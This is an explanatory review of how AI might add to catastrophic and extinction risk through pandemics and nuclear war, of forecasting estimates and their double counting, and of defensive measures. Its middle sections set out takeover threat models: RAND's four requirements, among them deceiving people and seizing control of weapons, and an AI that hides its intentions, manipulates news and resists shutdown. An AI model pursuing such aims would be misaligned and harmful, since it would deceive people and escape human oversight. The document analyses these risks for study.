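The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although no natural pandemic has come close to causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, the diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. Even so, the review found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

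By Vermeer's arithmetic, an engineered disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave about 820,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people, or all but one in 1.6 million.

A disease also kills only the people it infects. If N is the world's population, i the share of people infected and f the share of infected people who die, then:

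Survivors = N × (1 − i × f)

If a disease killed everyone who caught it, but 1% of people never caught it, 82 million people would survive. So beyond a certain point, how deadly a disease is matters less than whether it reaches everyone.

Vermeer's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help them spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger. There is some evidence that isolation works. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well regions could withstand a global catastrophe, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. They did better even though their health security was generally poorer, and strict border controls seem to have helped.

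The islands' experience with COVID-19 is an imperfect guide, because they reduced infections without having to prevent every one, and most kept trading. A place that depends on imported food or fuel might have to reopen its borders too early. But people would have much stronger reasons to stay isolated from a disease that killed nearly everyone, and only a few communities would have to stay isolated for humanity to survive.

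Extinction would therefore require further action against isolated groups after the pandemic had already destroyed most of society. The RAND researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. (Their climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis, though AI's part in it was unclear.) They found a reason to expect survivors of such a pandemic but no guarantee of any, which is more worrying than some confident summaries suggest.

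### Four things an AI system would need

The team identified four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction:

- **The aim.** The system would have to adopt extinction as its objective.
- **Physical control.** It would need control of key physical systems, such as those that launch nuclear weapons.
- **Influence over people.** It would have to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover what it was doing.
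- **Independence.** It would have to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

An AI system that tried to kill everyone might disable itself before it finished, because AI systems run in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and staff. The RAND researchers thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. To keep running without people, the system would need robots that could do a very wide range of jobs, including repairing one another.

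Vermeer says an attempt would fail if the system lacked any of the four, but he thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

Current systems seem to fall short. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the conclusion of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities overlap with RAND's requirements for physical control and deception. RAND also lists the aim of extinction and independence from people, but loss of control requires neither, because people could lose control of a system that still needed their help and was not trying to kill them. The safety report's conclusion may soon be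 out of date, since it was published in February and Axios notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

An AI system that met all four requirements would be an independent cause, because it would choose the catastrophe, obtain the means and carry out the plan. A faulty warning system, or a chatbot that helps a terrorist, could contribute to a catastrophe without meeting any of these requirements.

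Even if no AI system ever meets the four requirements, people might seek extinction and use AI as a tool. The Sociable quotes the RAND researchers' view that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and such an actor could be human. A human group would still need a weapon and secrecy, and would have to outlive almost everyone else to finish. AI might make some of this easier, but very few people have ever wanted human extinction.

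Vermeer says that none of the RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But a nuclear war that nobody wanted could start with a false alarm and kill billions of people. Ruling out AI systems with harmful aims would remove most of the extinction risk that the team identified, but much less of the risk of a global catastrophe, because accidents and ordinary wars account for more of that risk.

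Even the claim about accidents needs a qualification. The RAND researchers acknowledge that a collapsed society would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. If an accidental war left small groups of survivors and a drought or volcanic eruption later killed them, humanity would be extinct without anyone having intended it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins nevertheless think extinction would be very hard to cause, even through several disasters in combination.

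### An AI system with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory disputed RAND's conclusion a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI system should limit itself to the methods they studied. It also argued that trying to predict what something much cleverer than oneself would do is a poor way to estimate the danger.

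The Observatory's main objection is that an AI system could take control first and kill people later, if at all. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A reply in the comments below the article says it would have billions of years.

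Unlimited time would weaken most of the obstacles RAND found. An island might keep out a disease for two years, but its people could hardly hide from a hostile world government for centuries. The AI system could also keep people alive to run its power stations until it had machines to replace them, so it would not need to be independent of humans at the start. The Observatory is right on this point, and RAND's reasoning about survivors applies mainly to a single, fairly quick attack.

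However, time does not explain how the AI system would gain control, which is the hardest step. Rotterdam is a weak precedent because the Germans already had an army in the country. The Dutch could also expect most of them to survive an occupation, whereas people who expected extermination would have less reason to surrender. An AI system might get round this by hiding its intentions, or by manipulating the news and paying people to do its work, as the Observatory suggests. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

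One comment below the article objects that the reply changes the question, since RAND had chosen to study means of killing everyone. That is true, but the Observatory's question is arguably better for assessing the total danger from AI. It is less relevant to the danger from existing weapons. In the Observatory's scenario, nuclear weapons or pathogens would mostly serve to intimidate people, and the permanent loss of control could itself be the existential catastrophe, even without extinction.

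The reply also points out that RAND's researchers regarded the deception of officials and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks. They did not call these risks existential, because they thought humanity would probably survive one nuclear winter.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

A collapse from which humanity never recovered would also be an existential catastrophe. For nuclear war, this makes the effects on climate and food more important than the explosions.

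According to the theory of nuclear winter, if fires in burning cities are intense enough, they merge into firestorms and carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which helps keep it aloft. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

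*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers largely agree the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether much of it would get that high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates by Xia and colleagues that famine and other effects could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder consequences.

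The dispute over nuclear winter began in the early 1980s. The astrophysicist Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who introduced the idea, argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by changing the climate, a prospect now known as "self-assured destruction". Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory replied that the science was too uncertain to know whether this would happen. Larger studies then predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme early estimates, but supported the general theory. Researchers who returned to the subject after 2007 found that a war with today's smaller Russian and American arsenals could still cool the world as much as the coldest part of the last ice age.

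Ross points out that universities and civilian agencies are mostly on one side of the disagreement and nuclear weapons laboratories on the other. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down a danger that would make a first strike look self-defeating. This possible bias is a reason to read their papers carefully, but it doesn't settle how high soot would rise, and scientists who want disarmament may be biased too. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian research is not always dubious and that many of the uncertainties are real.

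The National Academies committee did not settle the matter either. It ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainties near the two ends of the causal chain, in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Nobody knows well how much fuel a modern city contains, how collapsed buildings burn, or how much firefighters could still do after an attack. Errors also multiply from one step to the next. If the amount of soot were uncertain by a factor of three, the share reaching the stratosphere by another three and the effect on crops by two, the highest estimate of lost food could be 18 times the lowest.

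The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gives the more alarming view in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and failed harvests and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". He compares the climate effects with those of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, after which about 75% of known species died out. Vermeer finds the same comparison reassuring because a nuclear war would produce less ash than the impact did. They can both be right, since a smaller version of that disaster could cause a worldwide famine and still leave many people alive.

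A nuclear war might also damage the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation through. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports modelling by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues, who found that a fairly small war in the tropics could do at least as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one further north. The extra radiation would make recovery harder because it would threaten crops in addition to the cold.

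Better evidence on nuclear winter is coming slowly. Toon says no US federal agency has set up a research programme on it. A United Nations scientific panel should publish its assessment in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described that work as still under way in November 2026. Until then, a government would be reckless to plan on the lower estimates. But even if the estimate of five billion deaths is right, about three billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1960. Nuclear winter is therefore a strong reason to expect a global catastrophe after a large nuclear war, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

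### Would civilisation recover?

There is little research on whether the survivors could rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point to only three works on what might lead to extinction or recovery after a collapse. Rankings of global threats do not help much. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked those two threats highest of 17. The commission compared the threats by the years of healthy life that people would lose between 2025 and 2100. By that measure, a disaster that killed 99% of people this year would be almost as bad as extinction, even though the survivors might rebuild.

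If a pandemic killed 99.99% of people at random, the population would probably recover from the 820,000 survivors. At 1% growth a year, it would return to eight billion in about 930 years. At 0.1%, closer to the growth rate of farming societies before industry, it would take about 9,200 years. Both periods are short compared with how long humanity has existed. But the survivors would be thinly spread, with only about 100 left in a city of a million. Many would have to find one another and learn to grow food before they could rebuild anything.

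A nuclear war would leave far more people alive but damage much of what they depended on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause a chain of failures in food, water and power supplies far from the explosions. Governments might be overwhelmed when people needed them most. The National Academies committee agrees that close connections between countries could spread the harm, but notes that these connections could also help with recovery. For example, a country with surplus food could send it abroad, but only if ships and ports still worked.

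Food is probably the most urgent problem. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research by the organisation ALLFED on "resilient foods", which could replace part of a failed harvest. It argues that the long-term effects of a nuclear war will depend crucially on how the food system adapts. This is plausible, but the evidence is still limited, and the article recommends pilot field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

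A collapse would be permanent only if no surviving society ever rebuilt. If ten regions each had an even chance of never recovering, and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 1 in 1,000. This is a good reason to expect recovery from most disasters, especially since survivors would still have books, tools and domesticated crops.

The regions' fates would not be fully independent, though. The same cold and loss of trade would affect them all, and earlier generations would have used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore in every region. If governments had used only half of their nuclear weapons, they could also fight again with the rest. The historical evidence on recovery is unclear. Indigenous peoples in the Americas survived losses of around 90%, but many of their states did not, and conquest makes it hard to tell whether those states could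 have recovered from disease alone. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would not face foreign conquerors, but they would also have no outside help.

Recovery from even a very severe nuclear war seems more likely than not, but nobody can responsibly put the chance of permanent collapse at zero. How much AI adds to existential risk through nuclear war depends heavily on that chance. An AI-caused increase of one percentage point in the chance of a large nuclear war would add 1 in 100,000 to existential risk if one such war in 1,000 led to permanent collapse, but 1 in 2,000 if one in 20 did.

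AI could also make recovery harder if people had come to depend on it. RAND's researchers expected data centres to stop working after a severe enough disaster. That would stop an AI system that was trying to cause human extinction, but it would also stop every AI system that people relied on to run power grids, write software or diagnose disease. A society that no longer had human specialists in these fields would have to train new ones without AI, and perhaps without anyone who remembered how to do the work.

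## Estimates of the risk and the problem of counting it twice

Forecasters who estimate existential risk usually divide it among causes such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. These categories overlap when AI contributes to a pandemic or a nuclear war. If a language model helped someone start a pandemic, a forecaster could count the disaster under AI, pandemics or both.

### Ord's table

The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which put the chance of existential catastrophe in the century after 2020 at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord's total of 1 in 6 also includes other dangers, such as climate change and unforeseen risks. He meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to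 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so either could be the larger.

Ord also did not specify whether the 1 in 10 covers the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI systems. He mentioned such misuse, but wrote mostly about an AI system that seizes control, which he considered the most plausible existential risk from AI. If the estimate does cover misuse, a pandemic that someone started with AI's help could be part of both the 1 in 10 and the 1 in 30, rather than only the 1 in 30. The same question arises for a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

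Adding two overlapping risks counts the overlap twice, so it has to come off once:

P(AI or pandemic) = P(AI) + P(pandemic) − P(both)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% from AI and 3% from pandemics, and that both figures include a 1% risk of a pandemic that AI helped to cause. The combined risk is then 12%, not 13%.

An error of one percentage point hardly matters to the total when each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. It matters more to someone who wants to know how much of the pandemic risk involves AI, which is a third in this example. The overlap can also be left out of both estimates. If each forecaster left these cases to the other, they would report 9% for AI and 2% for pandemics, and a reader who added these up would get 11% instead of 12%.

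The overlap also differs from the amount of risk that AI adds. If half of the pandemics in the overlap would have happened without AI, AI would add only half a percentage point of risk through pandemics.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

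The table gives the median forecasts, with Ord's figures for comparison. The specialists are different people in each row.

| | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (specialists) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

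Of AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely to cause a catastrophe and AI the most likely to cause extinction. Their probability of extinction from AI was about 18% of their probability of catastrophe from AI, but for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens the share was only 1% to 2%. They also thought extinction was about seven times as likely from nuclear weapons as from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord thought pathogens were over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's category is broader than extinction, but that alone doesn't explain why he ranked the two in the opposite order.

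The AI row probably includes some of the risk in the biological and nuclear rows. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that teams explaining how AI might cause a catastrophe cited biological and nuclear weapons among the means. The size of the overlap cannot be worked out from the totals, because the organisers asked about total risk separately. The superforecasters' figures for individual causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, less than their total of 9.05%. Double counting would tend to make the sum larger than the total, but the total may include causes the organisers did not ask about individually, and medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

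The specialists put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens 100 times higher than the superforecasters did, yet expected fewer biological attacks that would kill over 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that some specialists may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen, which the questions about attacks by states and other groups might not have covered. Or the specialists may not have considered the two answers together. Only seven of them completed the final survey on these risks, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so their 1% estimate is weak evidence of what biologists in general think.

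*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. The forecasts are also old, as they closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the superforecasters' estimates depended on how far AI would advance. In a later survey, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070.

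### When does a death toll count as caused by AI?

Forecasting questions need a rule for attributing deaths. For nuclear weapons, the tournament used a "but-for" test, which counted deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the preceding year. The test therefore included deaths from a nuclear winter as well as deaths from the explosions.

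If forecasters applied the same test to AI, they could count one war as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. A war that began with an AI system's false alarm would not have happened without the AI system or without the warheads. Counting it under both causes is reasonable, but the two probabilities then cannot simply be added, because the sum would include that war twice.

Other rules are narrower. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that requires AI actions to cause an incident directly. The incident must do at least $1 billion of damage, with each death counted as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough. Only direct damage counts. The two kinds of rule would treat the same events differently:

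| Event | But-for test | Direct-action rule |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker succeeds only because of a chatbot's help | Counts | Probably does not count |
| An attacker uses a chatbot but would have succeeded anyway | Does not count | Does not count |
| Leaders launch missiles after an AI system's false alarm | Counts, if the older system would not have raised it | Arguable |
| An AI system releases a pathogen itself | Counts | Counts |

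Most cases in which AI is a contributing cause fall in the first and third rows, where the choice of rule matters most. A low forecast under the direct-action rule would therefore not show that the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism is low.

The but-for test is hard to apply because often nobody could tell whether a particular attacker would have failed without AI. One possible solution comes from the tournament's question about laboratory leaks, in which an outbreak counted as 0.3 of an event if a panel thought there was a 30% chance that it had come from a laboratory. A panel could treat AI's help in the same way. Forecasters could also report the overlap separately. In the earlier example, they would give 9% for AI without a pandemic, 2% for pandemics without AI and 1% for both, and these do add up to 12%.

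### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this difficulty by asking about one event under different conditions, so participants did not have to decide whether the event would be an AI disaster. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then how that chance would change if language models reached various levels of ability.

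The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. At constant rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% at the higher rate. The increase doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world in which models passed the test that early might also be more dangerous in other ways.

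Experts in the study were also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. Nobody has observed such a scenario, so the estimates are evidence that experts find the safeguards promising, but they don't measure how well the safeguards work.

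AI advanced much faster than the participants expected. Most thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, before the study appeared. Models have improved a good deal since then.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now. Experts who thought the test was years away may have assumed that any model able to pass it could also guide a beginner through laboratory work. The Active Site trial used models from about the same time as o3 and found at most a modest benefit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing that result. They thought that if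 a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Doubling the original 0.3% gives 0.6%, so a present figure between 0.3% and 1.5% seems easier to defend than either of those figures.

None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. The tournament's threshold for catastrophe was more than 8,000 times the death toll of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people.

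### A 12% estimate and the half outside loss of control

A 2023 forum post, entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, addresses more directly how much of the danger comes from AI that people still control. It estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12% if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Loss of control accounted for 5.7 percentage points. The other 6.0 came from all other causes, including engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI had made more likely.

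Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that an AI "failure-mode" would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred. The analysts multiplied these to get about 17%. They then divided by 65%, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI.

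They then built a tree of 16 scenarios, which differed in how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems' aims matched those of their users. They judged how likely each scenario was, how often a catastrophe in it would involve loss of control, and how often the world would fail to recover. Averaged over the tree, 65% of the catastrophes did not involve loss of control, and about 35% of those were permanent:

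26% × 65% × 35% ≈ 6%

The first problem is that the 26% may include few AI-assisted terrorist attacks. Metaculus forecasters who read "AI failure-mode" as loss of control would have put such attacks under pandemics instead. If they read it that way, the analysts assigned 65% of the 26% to a kind of disaster that the forecasters had largely left out. The 26% also comes from dividing by 65%, which assumes that every AI catastrophe requires AGI by 2070. A chatbot or faulty warning system could contribute to one without it. If three of the 17 percentage points came from worlds without AGI by then, the 26% would fall to about 22%.

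The assumed chance of recovery affects the result even more. In every scenario, the analysts assumed that at least 20% of catastrophes other than loss of control would be permanent. One of their reasons was that a 95% fall in population would collapse civilisation, because survivors would lack the heavy machinery now needed to reach fossil fuels. That is possible, but the evidence on recovery is much too thin to support a minimum of 20%. If only 2% were permanent, which is close to the superforecasters' ratio of extinction to catastrophe for nuclear weapons, the 6% would fall to about 0.3%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a permanent collapse need not mean extinction.

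The half outside loss of control includes weapons, permanent dictatorship, and futures that fall far short of what humanity could have achieved. The last two need not kill anyone, so they fit awkwardly into a calculation that starts from the death of a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war caused partly by an AI system seeking power would count entirely as loss of control. That rule prevents double counting but makes the contribution of weapons look smaller.

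The analysts acknowledged that they used single numbers instead of ranges and did not have time to test their main claims thoroughly. Their work is a good reason not to assume that loss of control is the only danger from AI, but it is poor evidence that the other half of the risk is 6%.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Vermeer's team at RAND doubted that forecasts of human extinction were much use for policy. He notes in Scientific American that estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 often fall between 0% and 10%.

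*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally that forecasters can extrapolate from past events or reason from a theory, but extinction caused by AI is unlike anything in the past, and there is no adequate theory of it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the possible harms from advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is unknown.

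These objections are weaker for some of these risks, because pandemics have a historical record. Williams reports that tournament teams mostly put the historical rate of outbreaks that killed over 1% of humanity within five years at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. There is no such record for engineered pandemics or for wars that AI helped to start, so forecasters still have to guess at AI's contribution.

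Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible to this, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes an alternative to standard probability. He argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the "Belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. A probability estimated from the visible sides would be 1/3, which doesn't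 show how much is unknown.

For a catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is:

p = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 and an expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 both assign a probability of 25%, but the first has no ignorance and the second is ignorant of 99.6% of what matters. A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell the two experts apart.

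Lohn applies this to a study in which one group put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both groups could have reached these estimates with the same Belief of 0.0005 if they differed only in how strong they thought the case against catastrophe was. Lohn shows only that this is mathematically possible, because nobody asked the groups the questions needed to tell whether it happened. Their stated reasons suggest that they also differed over the case for catastrophe.

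The method can give very different results for the same levels of confidence in a catastrophe. Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident that one will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that these figures, too, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. The method also doesn't solve double counting, because someone still has to decide whether evidence about AI-assisted pandemics belongs under AI, pandemics or both.

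Forecasters have a reasonable reply. In a forum comment in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg accepts that nuclear war is a near-perfect example of a risk with no statistics of past experience, but argues that breaking the problem into pieces makes it easier to forecast. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* points out that people can track how probabilities change and hold forecasters accountable. It also argues that probabilities are clearer than vague words. "Unlikely" might mean 20% to one official and 0.1% to another.

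Forecasters are easiest to hold accountable on short-run questions. Most participants in the 2025 study expected the virology test result years later than it came, and superforecasters were more accurate than specialists about the Active Site trial. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in this way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock identified this slow feedback as a problem for forecasting tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before two of them helped to run that year's tournament. Lohn reports that researchers behind the AI risk studies he discusses now want to give more weight to alternative methods, including his. He would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask them how strong the evidence is on each side.

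## Defensive uses of AI and where prevention can act

Premise 4 is that defences will not fully offset what machine learning adds to the danger. It could be false, because AI can also help people make vaccines, detect outbreaks and try to prevent nuclear war. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues were fairly hopeful about safeguards, at least in one imagined scenario.

### Vaccines

In 2026, an experimental vaccine that University of Cambridge scientists designed with AI passed its first human trial. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that the scientists want it to protect against many coronaviruses at once, including some that now infect only bats. Manufacturers have to keep updating ordinary COVID-19 vaccines because the parts of the virus they target keep changing. The Cambridge team trained a model on genetic data from a whole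 group of coronaviruses and used it to find a target that changes much less.

The 39 healthy volunteers each received one of four doses. The researchers saw no serious safety problems and found some immune response to several coronaviruses. The response was modest and varied between people, perhaps because nearly everyone had already been exposed to the COVID-19 virus. This was a phase I trial, which mainly tests safety, so nobody yet knows whether the vaccine prevents disease. The team plans a phase II trial and hopes to use the same method against influenza.

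The trial also shows why defence may lag. It began in December 2021, and the results appeared in May 2026. For COVID-19 vaccines too, trials and manufacture took much longer than design. Moderna settled on its design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Instantaneous design would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. AI might shorten trials and manufacture somewhat by weeding out weak candidates or planning production, but it cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

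A vaccine that passed its trials before an outbreak would avoid much of this delay. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so broad vaccines developed in advance are probably the most valuable thing AI could contribute here.

### Disease surveillance

In an article reprinted by Portside, Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI could help scientists work out what a new virus is made of and help doctors diagnose patients sooner. Software can also search news and health records for signs of an unusual disease. Early detection, like early vaccination, matters because outbreaks can grow quickly. If cases double every week, officials who notice an outbreak two weeks sooner face a quarter as many cases.

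Containing an outbreak also depends on how quickly officials respond to warnings. At the end of December 2019, automated systems and the human editors of ProMED, a disease-alert service, picked up reports of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan. The Chinese authorities locked down the city more than three weeks later. Better software would have made little difference if officials had still waited, and too many false alarms could make them wait longer.

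### Nuclear warning and verification

Better warning systems could reduce false alarms, although officers might then trust the remaining ones too much. AI could also help verify whether countries are keeping their promises about weapons. Since New START expired, analysts have had fewer official figures and must rely more on other evidence, such as satellite images. In 2021, researchers outside government found new fields of Chinese missile silos in commercial images, and a program could search far more images than they could.

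AI analysis of satellite images would supplement inspections rather than replace them, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a bunker. Software that finds mobile missiles for arms control inspectors could also help a military plan a first strike. Missiles in silos raise this problem less because most silo locations are already known, so AI verification is safest for the weapons that are already easiest to check.

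### Do defenders have the advantage?

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* makes a good argument that defenders should have the advantage, because governments, research institutes and drug companies have more money and better facilities than attackers, who must also work in secret. But it warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use. It also reports a RAND team's conclusion that biology currently favours the attacker, since a single pathogen that got through could cause a global catastrophe.

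Money helps only if governments spend it before an attack, and health ministries are slower than small groups to adopt new tools. But an attacker has to get every step right without being noticed, so detecting a single step may be enough to stop the attack. On balance, premise 4 seems likely to hold for biology over the next few years, mainly because vaccines and hospitals take so long to prepare. What will happen after that is much harder to predict.

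The comparison works less well for nuclear weapons. Much of the danger there would come from governments' own use of AI, and a government can reduce that danger by keeping AI out of its nuclear command system. Doing so requires no scientific progress, but it does require some confidence that a rival isn't gaining an advantage.

### Three places to intervene

A catastrophe to which AI contributes also needs other causes, and people can try to remove any of the causes. They can act on the AI system, on the materials or weapons, or on society's ability to withstand the harm. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) similarly organises possible biological safeguards by the stage of an attack at which each would act.

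| Where to act | What this can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Dangerous help from models that a company controls, and machine control of a launch | Models outside anyone's control, attackers who do not need AI, and human misjudgement |
| Materials and weapons | Attempts that lack a vital ingredient, with or without AI, and some of the destruction in a war | States that can produce their own materials, and whatever weapons remain |
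| Society's resilience | Part of the harm from any outbreak or war | The attack itself and its first victims |

Where prevention would help most depends on how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose forecasters expected 0.3 successful biological attacks over some period without AI and 0.4 with it. Perfect safeguards on AI would bring the figure back to 0.3, while controls on materials that stopped half of all attacks would bring it down to 0.2. But if AI raised the figure to 3, the AI safeguards would still reduce it to 0.3, while the controls on materials would reduce it only to 1.5. The evidence on uplift is too weak to show which case is closer to the truth, and that is a good reason to do both.

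Several imperfect measures can also achieve more than one good one. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) compares biosecurity to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If three independent safeguards each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get past them all. The real share would probably be higher, since someone capable enough to get past one safeguard is more likely than average to get past the next.

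### What AI companies have done

Since 2025 the leading AI companies have applied stricter safeguards to models that reach certain capability thresholds in biology. Each company decides in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, tests each new model for it, and applies the safeguards if the model reaches that level or the company can no longer rule that out.

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. They included programs that block dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* counts this among the first cases of a major AI company activating such strict protections over biological risk. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, also as a precaution.

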